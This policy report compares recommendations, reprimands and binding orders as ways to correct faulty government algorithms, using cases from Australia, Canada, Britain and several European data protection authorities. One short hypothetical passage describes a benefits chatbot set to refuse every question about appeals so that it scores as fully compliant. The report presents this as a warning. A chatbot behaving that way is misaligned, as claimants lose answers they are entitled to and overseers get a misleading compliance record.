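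Audits had no detectable effect on mismanagement, which included badly completed documents and badly stored food. The reason may be that threats change deliberate behavior more than incompetence, but the estimate is too imprecise to show this. Mismanagement fell by an estimated 2%, with a margin of error from a 10% fall to a 6% rise, so audits may have reduced it as much as they reduced corruption.

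### Dutch courts and the national ombudsman

Hertogh (2001), in *Coercion, Cooperation, and Control*, asked whether coercion or cooperation does more to change policy, comparing the binding judgments of Dutch administrative courts with the national ombudsman's recommendations. He tentatively concluded that the ombudsman's reports were more likely to lead to lasting improvements. Ten Berge and Langbroek (2005), in *The surplus value of the ombudsman*, likewise concluded that Dutch ombudsmen make their own contribution to how well government works and do not merely supplement the courts.

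This is the best support for persuasion in the research, but neither work was an experiment. People take different kinds of disputes to courts than to ombudsmen, and an agency that has just lost a lawsuit may be unwilling to learn from it. A court also usually rules on one decision, while an ombudsman can ask who else the same fault has affected.

The ombudsman's advantage may therefore come from examining the whole system rather than from lacking the power to issue orders. An office that could both investigate like an ombudsman and issue orders would differ from both institutions Hertogh compared.

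### Reprimands in place of fines in Britain

The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) enforces data protection law and can fine public bodies or issue binding enforcement notices. In June 2022 the commissioner, John Edwards, began a two-year trial in which the office would fine public bodies only in the most serious cases. It would otherwise rely more on its other powers, especially published reprimands, which criticise a body without penalising it. Civil Service World reports that Edwards doubted whether large fines alone deter public bodies as well as they deter companies. He also wanted to speak to senior officials early on, "instead of being on the outside looking in" (Edwards, 2024, *Statement on the public sector approach*).

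According to the ICO's *Post-implementation review* (2024), the office issued 60 reprimands to public bodies during the trial, up from 39 in the previous two years, when the pandemic disrupted its work. It also issued four fines totalling £1.2 million, and estimates that the total could have reached £23.2 million under the old approach. The Cabinet Office, which had published the addresses of people on the New Year Honours list, paid £50,000 instead of a proposed £500,000.

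The trial had no control group because the ICO reduced fines for all public bodies at once, so nobody can tell how they would have behaved under the old policy. Complaints and data breach reports could not show the policy's effect either, because they lag behind events and depend on many other factors. The ICO's own economists evaluated the trial, although they had not designed or run it. They concluded that it was neither a straightforward success nor a failure.

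The trial allowed an unplanned comparison, because the ICO lowered fines everywhere but concentrated its extra meetings and advice on central government. Data protection officers advise an organisation on privacy law and monitor its compliance. Those in central government reported more support from senior leaders, while several in the wider public sector, including local councils, said that the weaker threat of fines had made it harder to argue for resources. Some public bodies believed for a while that the ICO had stopped regulating them.

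This pattern suggests that the regulator's attention helped and that lower fines alone did some harm. It does not prove either, because government departments differ from councils in many other ways, including how much money and specialist staff they have.

The ICO's review mentions outside critics only briefly. Some thought the approach too lax, while others wanted the ICO to extend it to private companies. In the ICO's *Statement on the public sector approach from the Permanent Secretary of DSIT* (2024), the head of the science and technology department welcomed the results on behalf of senior civil servants in Whitehall, who had an obvious interest in lower fines.

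Edwards has since decided to keep the approach. Local Government Lawyer's *Information watchdog to continue with its public sector approach to data protection* reports his argument that fines can hurt the people a breach has already harmed, by cutting the budgets of the services they use. He said the ICO can go to senior officials, select committees or Parliament instead. As an example of progress, he noted that almost half of Scotland's local authorities had reached at least 90% compliance on people's requests for their own data, though this means more than half had not.

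### What officials say about reprimands

The ICO also surveyed data protection officers, and 22 from central and devolved government answered at the end of the trial. Twenty of them said published reprimands were important for learning and sharing good practice. The Department for Work and Pensions, for example, had changed some of its procedures after a breach at another organisation. Eight officers thought the ICO's greater engagement had improved compliance, and eight saw no change.

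Most officers said that reprimands deter, usually because senior managers dislike bad publicity. One told a workshop that public criticism was "much more significant than a fine". Another found it helpful that the ICO had still fined some bodies, because this kept the risk real. Officers also cited the fines that the ICO would otherwise have imposed to show managers what a breach might cost. The threat of fines may therefore explain part of the reprimands' effect.

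These answers should be treated with some caution, because the officers were replying to a regulator that could reprimand their employers, and their work gets easier when managers take privacy seriously. They were also describing their managers' motives secondhand. The publicity that managers supposedly feared was sometimes slight. The ICO's web page for one police force's reprimand received 345 views in well over a year.

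The trial provides little evidence about binding orders, because it replaced fines with reprimands while the ICO kept its power to issue enforcement notices. The ICO issued fewer of those notices than it had expected. Fines also differ from orders because an agency can pay a fine without changing its scoring tool, whereas an enforcement notice can require the change.

### When an agency cannot find the fault

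In Querétaro and Brazil, the people under scrutiny generally knew what the rules required. An examiner who approves a disguised shopping mall can stop, and a warning gives them a reason to. Officials responsible for a faulty AI system may want to fix it but not know how. The ICO's review cites the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, as saying that compliance depends on whether people understand the rules, are willing to follow them and are able to. Sanctions mainly affect willingness.

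The hypothetical benefits agency has one fault of each kind. A programmer could find the care-scoring tool's rule about blank answers in an afternoon. If the agency leaves it unfixed for a year, the likely reasons are cost, inertia or embarrassment, and the evidence from Brazil suggests a credible penalty would help. The chatbot's wrong deadlines are harder to fix because they appear with some wordings of a claimant's question and not others. The agency may also be unable to inspect a model it bought from a supplier, and a fine would not help its engineers work out what to change.

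An agency needs to understand a model to repair it but not to switch it off, so inability is a weaker excuse for ignoring a suspension order. Sanctions could therefore work reasonably well to enforce an order to stop using the chatbot, even if they did little to enforce an order to make it accurate. But a penalty would not supply the staff to replace the scoring tool.

Pressure can also make officials too cautious. More rejections were probably an improvement in Querétaro, where most applications were flawed. But a benefits agency afraid of being punished for its chatbot's mistakes might program it to refuse every question about appeals. The chatbot would stop giving false deadlines, but claimants would get no answer. An overseer who counted only wrong answers would record this as full compliance.

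Lagunes's report in Querétaro gave managers specific problems to act on, and British officials valued reprimands partly as lessons. An overseer with engineers on its staff could similarly find the wordings that make the chatbot give the wrong deadline and pass them to the agency. The agency would then be less able to say that it could not find the fault, and if it still did nothing, a sanction would make more sense.

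## Cases where an overseer could only recommend

Australia's Integrated Assessment Tool is the closest real system to the hypothetical care-scoring tool. It became mandatory in November 2025 for older people seeking government-funded support at home. Iain Anderson, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, investigated it in 2026. The law allows him to make recommendations and to ask an agency to say by a set date how it will act on them, as he explained in *What if the computer is wrong?* (2025), which arose from one man's complaint. He could not order the health department to change the tool.

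An assessor interviews the older person and records the answers. One algorithm uses the answers to set a funding level, and another assigns a priority category. The funding algorithm follows fixed rules, according to *Aged care single assessment system*, an outline by Australia's national auditor (the ANAO). Healthed's *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care* also calls it rules-based, and the department says it is not AI. If it does follow fixed rules, engineers should find it much easier to explain and repair than a language model.

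### Why assessors cannot change the result

A human formally makes the decision. An internal email in the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026) explains that an official called an assessment delegate approves a person's access to care and then decides on a funding level. But the Aged Care Act requires the delegate to follow the methods set out in the rules made under it, and for home support that means using the algorithm. The delegate is therefore legally responsible for a result that he or she cannot change.

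In *Senate Speech*, Scarr (2026), an opposition senator, traced this ban to page 37 of a user guide for assessors. He said that the rule cited in the guide did not mention overriding, and that nobody had raised the matter when the rules came before the Senate committee that checks such legislation, on which he sits. Anderson later concluded that the law gives assessors no authority to replace a result. Both can be right, because a rule that prescribes one method excludes any other even if it never mentions overrides. But Scarr's account suggests that parliament did not knowingly approve the ban.

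A campaigner's petition, *End algorithm-only aged care assessments. Let a qualified human decide*, cites emails released under freedom of information law as showing that the department warned the aged care minister, Sam Rae, three days before the rollout. A petition is a weak source, but if it is right, Rae let the ban go ahead after a warning, and an overseer who reversed it would have been overruling a minister. In the hypothetical tool, by contrast, no elected official had chosen the contractor's default.

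### From rollout to report

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 2025 | The tool becomes mandatory, and assessors cannot replace its results |
| 9 February 2026 | An independent MP challenges the minister about it in parliament |
| Mid-April 2026 | The ombudsman announces an investigation |
| 2 July 2026 | The Senate passes a bill to restore the override, and the minister promises human oversight |
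| August 2026 | The Senate votes to scrap the automated assessments |
| 6 October 2026 | The department publishes information about the funding algorithm |
| 26 October 2026 | The ombudsman reports |
| January 2027 | The government expects to open a review route for exceptional circumstances |
| First half of 2027 | An independent review is due |

Members of parliament raised concerns about the Integrated Assessment Tool before Anderson, the ombudsman, began investigating. *Aged Care Minister responds to concerns over Integrated Assessment Tool algorithm* (Egan, 2026) reports that in February the MP Monique Ryan asked Rae whether the reforms were "robo aged care" and complained that experienced clinicians could not override the algorithm. By April, families, assessors and advocacy groups had made hundreds of complaints about the tool, according to HelloCare's *Ombudsman investigating complaints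 about aged care tool* (2026). Critics quoted in that article objected that the ombudsman would examine the complaints but not the algorithm.

They were partly right. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) reports that Anderson did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct or establish how often people got the wrong one. But he found that the department had run the tool unreasonably. Public information did not adequately explain how an assessor's answers produced a result, and he called the tool a "technological black box".

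He also found that the department, which was introducing a new automated system, had not complied with two recommendations of the royal commission into Robodebt, the popular name for Centrelink's automated debt scheme. The first was that people affected by an automated decision should get a plain-language explanation and a way to challenge it, and that the public should be able to see the rules and algorithms behind it. The second was to give a body the job of auditing such decisions. The government had accepted all the royal commission's recommendations, at least in principle, almost three years earlier, in November 2023.

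The department defended its preparation by citing 22,000 live trials of the tool's questions in 2023 and more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25, which it had used to adjust the funding algorithm. But officials had reportedly conceded at a Senate hearing that nobody trialled the algorithm before the rollout. Anderson's explanation partly reconciles these accounts. The trials and consultations involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation, so the department's extensive testing did not cover the arrangement that now decides people's funding.

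### "Noted"

Anderson's central recommendation was a law that would let delegates substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or not in the older person's best interests. The department "noted" the recommendation, meaning it neither agreed nor refused, and pointed instead to a narrower process for escalating complex cases.

Rae's account sounds more positive. He said the government had accepted all the remaining recommendations, fully or in principle. This fits with the department's reply if "remaining" means every recommendation except the one about overrides, which seems the natural reading. The department may have written "noted" partly because it cannot promise that parliament will pass a law. But ministers can introduce bills, and Rae's party had voted against one that would have done much of what Anderson wanted.

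An acceptance rate would count the override as one recommendation among several, although the override would have changed people's results most directly.

The agreed changes could still help, because a family that can see how the answers produced a funding level may spot a mistake and ask for a review. By about the middle of 2026, people had made 989 requests for review and officials had finalised 606, according to Aged Care Guide, an information site. Applicants withdrew 215 requests, and another 102 had no legal standing. Officials upheld 92 decisions and changed or set aside 132, which is 22% of the finalised cases but 59% of those in which they either upheld the decision or changed it.

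Neither percentage is an error rate for the tool, since people with surprising results are more likely to complain. The reviews also probably corrected recording mistakes better than flaws in the formula. A reviewer can fix an answer that the assessor recorded wrongly and run the algorithm again. But if the answers were right and the formula gave them too little weight, a reviewer who must use the same formula will presumably get the same result. Anderson's proposed override was meant for people whose answers were underweighted in this way.

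### What moved the minister

The strongest pressure came from the Senate, where the government has no majority. Anne Ruston, the opposition's aged care spokeswoman, introduced a bill that would let assessors change a result they judged inaccurate. HelloCare (2026) reports that the bill would also require assessment notices to explain how the tool was used, and would let anyone assessed since November 2025 seek a reassessment. *Labor's failed aged care reforms cop another whack from the Senate* (Australian Greens, 2026) lists the Greens, the opposition Coalition and the independent senator David Pocock as co-sponsors.

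The Senate passed the bill on 2 July. *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm* (Egan, 2026) describes Rae as "cornered" into promising that the government would devise its own form of human intervention after consultation over the winter. Anderson's recommendation cannot have prompted the promise, which came almost four months before his report. His investigation may have helped by keeping the subject in the news and making it harder to dismiss the critics as partisan, but senators and MPs had been demanding an override before he started.

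Anderson has a better claim to some credit for the information the department published on 6 October, 20 days before his report came out. By then the department had probably seen his provisional findings and knew he was about to criticize its secrecy. He welcomed the release but said it was not yet clear whether outside experts could use the information to reproduce people's results. The timing suggests that he influenced the release but doesn't prove it, because the department was also under political pressure to explain the tool.

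The Senate could not get what it wanted either, because a bill needs both houses and the government controls the House of Representatives, where the petition accuses it of blocking the bill. The Australian Greens' *Labor humiliation* reports that the Senate voted in August to scrap the automated assessments, but at the time of Anderson's report assessors still had to use the tool and accept its results. By then ministers had faced an ombudsman, a hostile Senate, bad publicity and an open letter from 21 federal politicians, and had conceded a review route. Political pressure achieved more than the recommendation did, but it did not restore the general override.

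The difference between the review route and an override depends on the word "exceptional". Suppose an assessor thinks the tool gives too little to a man with motor neurone disease, who can still dress himself this month but soon won't be able to. An override would let the delegate correct the result immediately. Under the government's plan, the man may first have to show that his circumstances are exceptional, which they are not if the formula gives too little to everyone with his condition. The opposition argues that only legislation can guarantee human review. The government has not yet opened the review route, which might achieve nearly as much if it is well designed and has broad criteria.

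An override also has drawbacks. The department says that funding is limited and that a standard method distributes it more consistently. If assessors in one city changed results generously and those in another rarely did, people with the same needs would receive different amounts. More generous funding levels would also not create more places. The petition cites a television investigation by *Four Corners* that found more than 4,800 people died in 2024–25 while waiting for care they had already qualified for. Those deaths occurred before the tool was mandatory.

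### If Anderson could have given an order

A power to give orders would have helped less here than one might expect, because the department could not let delegates depart from the prescribed method without breaking the Aged Care Act. The order would have to bind whoever makes the rules, or parliament. An ombudsman who ordered parliament to change the Act would repeat Mkhwebane's mistake with the Reserve Bank, and would also take sides between two elected houses that disagreed.

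An order to publish the algorithm would have been more realistic. Anderson might have issued one in the spring, and families could have used the information in their reviews months earlier. He could also have ordered the department to test the current version against the judgement of experienced clinicians, which would have produced the evidence his investigation lacked.

Suspension would have been hard to justify without that evidence, because an overseer who did not know how often the tool was wrong could not have said whether stopping it would help more people than it hurt. According to the ANAO, about 113,150 people were already waiting for an assessment in October 2025, just before the tool became mandatory, and the average wait was 53.5 days. Assessors had recently used their own judgement, which would have made a return to manual decisions easier. But the new scheme has eight funding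 levels instead of four, so they could not simply have gone back to the old method.

The independent review of the funding and priority algorithms may supply some of that evidence in 2027, when the tool will have been in use for more than a year. If assessments continue at roughly the 2024–25 pace of 200,000 a year, an error in 1% of them will affect about 2,000 people in the first year.

### Cancellations that had already stopped

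Anderson faced a simpler legal question over the Targeted Compliance Framework, and got a friendlier reception. The framework monitors whether unemployed people apply for jobs, attend appointments and meet the other conditions of their benefits. In 2022 parliament changed the law to require officials to consider a person's circumstances before cancelling a payment. The employment department had developed the change itself, but nobody updated the largely automated system to include the new step, according to iTnews' *Job seekers had payments cancelled unlawfully by gov IT system*.

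The system went on to cancel 964 people's payments unlawfully between April 2022 and July 2024, according to Green Left's *Ombudsman releases scathing report on 'Robodebt 2.0'* (2025). These cancellations ended when the head of the department intervened. Another 45 people lost payments under a different section of the law, and the department did not pause those decisions until 24 September 2024, according to a footnote in the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework*. The two groups make up the 1,009 people the department later counted.

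Anderson published his report on 6 August 2025, more than ten months after the second pause. He found that the cancellations were contrary to law and that their effect on people was likely "profound, if not catastrophic". The department and Services Australia, which pays the benefits, accepted his recommendations, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Ombudsman uncovers adverse and systematic impacts of automation in TCF* (2025).

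This case is weak evidence that recommendations can persuade, because the agencies had little to lose by agreeing. They had already stopped the cancellations, the illegality was plain, and defending it would have meant defending a failure to apply their own reform. Anderson did not have to persuade anyone to switch off a system that ministers still wanted. His report explained publicly how the failure had happened and what safeguards the agencies would need before making such decisions again.

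Agreeing to those safeguards is easier than delivering them. According to IDM, the consulting firm Deloitte had found the framework's computer system "increasingly unstable". Austaxpolicy's *Final report Targeted Compliance Framework assurance review* says the department also commissioned an independent review of whether anyone could trace the rules in the software back to the law and policy behind them. An agency that cannot trace its rules this way may sincerely accept a recommendation and still be unable to say when it has carried it out. In Anderson's earlier follow-up of ten other reports, agencies had fully implemented fewer than half of the recommendations they accepted.

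An order to stop would have been easy to defend because it would only have enforced the 2022 law. But by the time Anderson reported, there was nothing left to stop. During the two years when an order could have protected people, he apparently had not found the fault and so had no reason to issue one.

Routine testing might have found the fault. Soon after the law changed, an overseer could have asked the department to test the system with an imaginary job seeker who had missed appointments because of a hospital stay, and to show where an official considered this. If the cancellations came at a steady rate, catching the fault after six months would have spared about 750 of the 964 people. The department would probably have agreed to stop if shown the result, since it stopped on its own when it eventually noticed the fault.

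The department halted one type of cancellation in July and a similar type in September. The delay suggests that an overseer could also help by looking for related faults. An order limited to decisions already known to be unlawful would have left the same gap, but a good investigator, with or without the power to give orders, would have asked in July whether the fault affected other parts of the system.

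### The police and the face search

A Canadian case from 2021 followed a similar course, except that the agency denied breaking the law. In October 2019 the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), the federal police force, bought licences for software from Clearview AI, an American company that had copied billions of photographs from websites without asking the people in them. The software let an officer upload a picture of a face and search for matches.

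The force at first wrongly told the office of Daniel Therrien, then the federal Privacy Commissioner, that it was not using the software. It publicly admitted that it was in February 2020, after press coverage of Clearview, and Therrien's office began an investigation. Clearview withdrew from Canada that July, while federal and provincial privacy offices were investigating the company. Therrien did not report on the police until June 2021, almost a year after they had lost access.

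Therrien could only make recommendations. He concluded that the RCMP had broken the Privacy Act, because a public body may not collect personal information from a company that obtained it unlawfully. The RCMP replied that the Act did not expressly require it to check whether a supplier had acted lawfully, and that such a duty would be unreasonable. It still agreed to his recommendations, which included training its staff and properly assessing new technologies before using them.

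This case shows that an agency can change without admitting fault. The RCMP could accept better procedures and still keep its legal argument, which mattered for its other suppliers. If Therrien had issued a binding order based on his reading of the Act, the force would have had a strong reason to fight him in court. But a win for him would have settled the law for every federal agency. Without one, he had to ask parliament to make the duty explicit.

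The agreement did not settle the matter in practice either. The RCMP set up a programme to vet new technology, but in 2024 Therrien's successor, Philippe Dufresne, reported that the force had again failed to check properly how some private suppliers collected their data. This time the data was for tools that monitor social media and other online sources.

The false denial is also relevant to the claim that agencies are more open with an overseer who cannot give orders. Therrien had no power to order the RCMP to stop, and his office still got a wrong answer. The answer may have been an honest mistake, since individual officers in a large force can try out software without telling headquarters. In that case, the force needed a better record of its own tools more than goodwill towards the commissioner.

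### Experts with their own AI tools

Some uses of AI involve no central system that an overseer could suspend. In October 2026, the European Ombudsman issued a decision on the use of AI by outside experts who evaluate bids for EU funding. An expert might paste a bid into a chatbot on a home computer and ask for a list of weaknesses. The applicant sees only the scores and comments, and may suspect that AI wrote them if they are generic or get a basic fact wrong.

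That suspicion is hard to prove, because people also write generic comments and misread bids, and software that claims to detect AI writing makes mistakes. Even the institution running the competition may not know what its experts did. An ombudsman can inspect the institution's files and ask what it told the experts, but the files may not show that an expert used a chatbot.

The remedies also differ. An institution could ask new experts to evaluate a disputed bid, the equivalent of an individual override. It could tell experts which AI uses it allows, such as correcting grammar, require them to declare any others, and forbid them to upload confidential bids to outside services. A binding order could impose any of these rules, but the institution would still depend on experts to follow them at home. The power to give orders therefore adds less here than it would for the scoring tool, which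 the agency's engineers could switch off.

### Investigations that attract less attention

All these cases became known because someone was angry or because the software had already caused a scandal. An agency that corrects a faulty letter after one call from an ombudsman's investigator rarely makes the news. Famous cases therefore probably exaggerate how often agencies resist, and they may exaggerate how much publicity helps, since most complaints get none.

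In April 2026, the month he announced the aged-care investigation, Anderson's office reported the results of 14 recommendations he had made to the National Disability Insurance Agency. They concerned how the agency handles requests for assistive technology, meaning equipment that helps disabled people with daily tasks. According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *NDIA implements Ombudsman's assistive technology recommendations* (2026), the agency accepted 12 and carried out all of them. It improved its communication with participants and commissioned a new system for managing their records. The case did not concern automated decisions, but it shows that an agency can make fairly substantial changes without an order or a fight in parliament.

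Nobody can know what would have happened in these cases if the overseer had been able to give orders. Rae might have restored the override in July 2026 to avoid being ordered to, or the department might have spent that year in court while the tool kept running. Comparing the aged-care tool with the job-seeker system does not settle the question. The aged-care tool was lawful, still in use and backed by ministers, while the agencies had already stopped the unlawful part of the job-seeker system.

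A fairer sample would come from an ombudsman's own files. A researcher could draw 100 complaints about automated decisions at random, including those that staff settled by telephone, and record how long each fault lasted after the office first raised it. This would show how often the agency knew about a fault, could have fixed it, and left it in place, though not what a binding order would have achieved.

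## Cases where a regulator ordered a system changed or stopped

Anderson could only recommend that Australia's health department change its assessment tool, but European data protection authorities can issue orders under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that also applies in Norway. An authority can order a body to make its use of data comply with the law by a set date, which may mean reconfiguring the system. It can also ban the use of the data temporarily or permanently, which in practice suspends or ends the system, and order the body to erase the data it has collected. Each country decides whether its authority may also fine public bodies.

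The authority needs a legal ground to act. A public body must have a lawful basis for using personal data, usually a statute that gives it the task, and must meet stricter conditions for sensitive data such as fingerprints. It must tell people what it does with their data, collect no more than it needs, and assess the risks before starting anything likely to endanger people's rights. The GDPR also restricts important decisions that software makes without real human involvement. Data must be accurate and its use fair, so an authority could in principle object to a system's results as well as its lawful basis.

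| Country and system | What the authority did | What happened to the system |
|---|---|---|
| Norway, contact-tracing app | Gave notice of a temporary ban in June 2020 | The health institute switched it off four days later |
| Sweden, fraud-risk model | Opened a review in June 2025 but issued no order | The agency withdrew it about two months later |
| Austria, job-seeker scoring | Banned it in August 2020 | The employment service abandoned it, and a court annulled the ban in 2025 |
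| Ireland, facial matching for a public services card | Gave the department nine months in June 2025 to find a lawful basis or stop | The department appealed and missed the deadline |
| Greece, surveillance of asylum camps | Fined the ministry in April 2024 and gave it three months to comply | Unclear |

### Off before the order arrived

Norway's public health institute launched Smittestopp, a Covid-19 contact-tracing app, on 16 April 2020. The app tracked users' movements and contacts so that the institute could alert anyone who had been near an infected person. On 8 May the data protection authority, Datatilsynet, warned that it intended to issue orders about the institute's risk analysis and its records of how it used the data. On 12 June it gave notice of a temporary ban on processing personal data (Datatilsynet, *Varsel om vedtak om midlertidig forbud mot å behandle personopplysninger*,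 2020).

The Norwegian Institute of Public Health had until 23 June to reply, according to *Temporary suspension of the Norwegian Covid-19 contact tracing app* (2020), a notice from the EDPB, the board that brings together Europe's data protection authorities. The institute deactivated the app on 16 June, 39 days after the first warning, and said it would delete all the data, but it never accepted the criticism. In the institute's *NIPH stops collection of personal data in Smittestopp* (2020), its director, Camilla Stoltenberg, said the halt would delay the app's development and testing and leave Norway less able to prevent outbreaks. DataGuidance's *Norway* (2020) reports that the institute repeated its disagreement in its formal reply.

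Datatilsynet objected on grounds of proportionality. It considered the app too intrusive to be justified while the virus was spreading so little, according to Research Live's *Norway suspends contact tracing app*. The low infection rate also made it hard to collect evidence that might have strengthened the case for the app. There were 600,000 active users, and the institute was testing the app in three municipalities, but there were too few confirmed cases to tell whether it alerted the right people.

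A complete ban ends any trial of whether the app works. Datatilsynet could have let the institute continue the trial in the three municipalities while stopping the app everywhere else, although a trial with so few infections could easily have shown nothing. Norway abandoned this version in September and in December launched a replacement that kept contact records on users' own phones. The country had no national tracing app for about six months. Nobody can say whether the gap led to more infections, because nobody had shown that the first app worked.

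In Sweden, the regulator did not threaten a ban. The social insurance agency, Försäkringskassan, used a machine-learning model to select parents for fraud investigations when they claimed a benefit for staying at home with a sick child. An analysis published in November 2024 by the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports (2024) and the newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* found that the model was more likely to wrongly select people from groups that have historically faced discrimination. It also described parents left without money for essentials. The official who oversaw the algorithm denied wrongdoing.

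The Swedish data protection authority, IMY, opened a review in June 2025, citing the newsroom's article in its *Tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen*. IMY asked how the agency used personal data, and AI in particular, to choose people for checks. The agency answered on 5 September that it had stopped using the model a little over a month earlier and had no current plans to bring it back. IMY closed the case on 18 November without making a finding, according to its *Beslut efter tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen* (2025).

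The agency kept the model for about six months after the press reports, then dropped it within roughly two months of hearing from IMY, a regulator that could ban it. Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model* credits both the journalists and IMY. The timing suggests that IMY's letter had more effect than the bad publicity, but the agency may have had its own reasons for stopping. A letter asking the same awkward questions might also have worked if it had come from an ombudsman with no power to ban the model.

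By withdrawing the model, the agency avoided a ruling on whether it had been lawful. IMY could have examined past use but saw no reason to investigate further, so parents the model had wrongly selected got no official finding to rely on. Anderson, by contrast, reported on Australia's unlawful benefit cancellations after they had stopped. The Swedish agency has no current plans to build a similar model but remains free to do so.

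### The ban that a court annulled five years later

Austria's public employment service, the AMS, designed a system to estimate job seekers' chances of finding work. It put each person in a high, medium or low category, which affected the support and funding they could get. In August 2020, before the nationwide launch, Austria's data protection authority banned the AMS from using the system from January 2021 unless it had a suitable legal basis by then.

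The AMS won its first court case that December. Netzpolitik's *Automatisierte Entscheidungen* reported that the system could be used nationwide from the spring, but it never was. In 2023 a higher court overturned the ruling and called for a fresh review. On 1 September 2025 the lower court again decided for the AMS, according to Eurofound (2025), an EU agency that studies working conditions. By then the AMS had already had to delete all the system's data and had abandoned the project, as VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm* reports.

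Much of the case depended on whether the software or the advisers made the decisions. PPC Land, a trade news site, reports that the court found the advisers did. They interviewed each job seeker first, were trained to judge a person's prospects themselves, and could correct the system's score if they disagreed. These findings are good evidence of what advisers were allowed to do, but weaker evidence of what they would have done with a full caseload. Green's survey of the research suggests that people often fail to catch an algorithm's mistakes even when they have the authority to correct them. A system could therefore pass the court's test even if its scores determined most decisions in practice.

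Australia's aged-care tool would have been less likely to pass that test, because officials cannot change its result. But the GDPR allows fully automated decisions if a law authorises them and includes safeguards, so a European government could still legislate for such a tool.

The Austrian ban was legally wrong, but the authority was not obviously careless, since Austrian judges disagreed with one another for years. The ruling against the ban also did not establish that the system put people in the right categories. The AMS lost its work on the system and the data it would have needed to start again. Because the system never ran nationwide, there is no way to tell whether job seekers missed out on better-targeted help or escaped an unfair label.

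Deleting the data made the ban irreversible, even though a court could annul it. An authority can avoid this by telling an agency to stop using the data and block access to it until any appeal is over. For the hypothetical care-scoring tool, deleting old scores would protect applicants' privacy, but it would also destroy the record of who ranked too low because of blank answers, which the agency would need to correct those errors.

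### A deadline that passed in Ireland

People in Ireland must register for a Public Services Card to get welfare payments. During registration, the Department of Social Protection turns their photograph into a facial template, a set of measurements that software can compare with other faces. The department long denied that this involved biometric data and called the result an "arithmetic template", according to the Irish Examiner's *Department facing 24 legal actions over use of biometric data* (2026).

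The department had already fought the Data Protection Commission over the card. In August 2019, after a 22-month investigation, the commission ruled that there was no lawful basis for requiring the card for services outside welfare, such as first-time passport applications. It ordered the department and other public bodies to stop. The Irish Examiner's *Data Protection Commissioner has marked Government's card with PSC outcome* reports that the department refused, then appealed when the commission moved to enforce its ruling. They settled in December 2021, in the week the appeal was due in court, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Data watchdog and DSP settle Public Services Card dispute* (2021).

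The Data Protection Commission had set the facial templates aside for a separate inquiry, which it opened in July 2021 and finished in June 2025. Its *Inquiry concerning the Department of Social Protection* lists four failures: the department had no lawful basis for collecting the templates, kept them unlawfully as a result, did not tell people enough about what it was doing, and left required details out of its risk assessment. The commission fined the department €550,000 and ordered it to stop using biometric data in registration within nine months unless it could identify a lawful basis.

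The government could avoid this suspension order by getting parliament to pass a clear law. The commission said it was not challenging the policy behind the registration scheme, and it found no evidence of poor security. The democratic objection largely doesn't apply to an order like this, because elected politicians can keep the system if they are willing to approve it openly. EU legislators had similarly passed a law for the police agency Europol in 2022, after a regulator ordered the agency to delete data.

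Ireland's government did not pass such a law within the nine months. The department appealed to the High Court in July 2025 and missed the 9 March 2026 deadline, according to Irish Legal News' *Privacy campaigners warn of ‘legal quagmire’ with PSC ID plan* (2026). A spokesperson told the Irish Examiner that the commission was not concerned that the process had "caused harm", only that the existing law was not clear and precise enough. This describes the commission's objection fairly, but the missing legal basis is still serious because the system covers up to 70% of the population and people cannot get their benefits without it.

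Meanwhile the government was finding more uses for the card. A 2026 bill would let people choose to use it as general proof of identity or age. Farries (2026), who directs a digital policy centre at University College Dublin, pointed out to a parliamentary committee in May that the bill covered how people use the card but did not appear to address the legality of the facial data behind it. The Irish Times' *Changes to Public Services Card will create ‘de facto’ national ID card* (2026) reported in September that holders would be able to add their date of birth to the card for identification. As more people rely on the card, it becomes harder for a court to order anything that disrupts it.

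The appeal also limited what the commission could say in public. At the May hearing, one of its officials said the commission and the department had begun discussing possible legislation, but the department had then appealed and the matter was now for the court. The official declined to say much more about the facial data, according to a transcript in VideoParliament's *William Aird* (2026). An ombudsman whose recommendation the department had refused could have used the same hearing to press for a change in the law.

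Most of the delay up to that point came from the commission, which took 47 months to investigate and decide. Another 11 months passed between the order and the hearing. The power to give orders does not speed up the investigation that comes first, and may slow it down if the overseer expects a court challenge. The appeal could add years. Daragh O'Brien, a data protection consultant, expects the case to reach the Court of Justice of the EU and cost hundreds of thousands of euros in legal fees, according to the Irish Examiner's *Government’s appeal of fine over Public Services Card*.

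During an appeal that long, whether the order applies in the meantime may matter more than who eventually wins. In a 2026 case about TikTok, Ireland's Supreme Court considered when judges should pause a regulator's order. Irish Legal News' *Supreme Court* (2026) reports that judges should consider how applying the order during the appeal would affect the company, and how pausing it would affect the public interest the order serves. The court left the order against TikTok paused.

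A benefits agency that wanted to keep its care-scoring tool running could ask a judge for the same pause. It would say how many staff it would need to rank applicants by hand and how long people would wait. The overseer would need equally concrete evidence of how many people the tool misranked and what happened to them. An overseer that had investigated only the legal basis for the data would lack that evidence, and might lose the argument over the pause even with a strong legal case.

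### An order to finish the paperwork

Greece's migration ministry uses two systems, Centaurus and Hyperion, in its camps for asylum seekers. Centaurus combines cameras and drones with AI software that analyses people's behaviour, and Hyperion checks fingerprints at the entrances, according to EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. The Greek group Homo Digitalis and two other organisations complained about both systems in February 2022. The data protection authority fined the ministry €175,000 in April 2024, which Homo Digitalis said was the largest penalty ever imposed on a Greek public body (Homo Digitalis' *The Hellenic Data Protection Authority fines the Ministry of Migration and Asylum* (2024)).

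The Hellenic Data Protection Authority found that the ministry had not cooperated properly and that its risk assessments were "substantially incomplete". The fine included €100,000 for failing to assess the systems thoroughly before buying and installing them. Solomon (2024), a Greek investigative outlet, reports that the authority also ordered the ministry to comply fully within three months, and that the ministry could face a larger fine if it did not hand over the requested documents and information.

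The deadline passed in the summer of 2024, and it is unclear whether the ministry met it. Eleftherios Chelioudakis of Homo Digitalis had told Solomon that a high fine "means nothing by itself" and that the ministry still had to comply.

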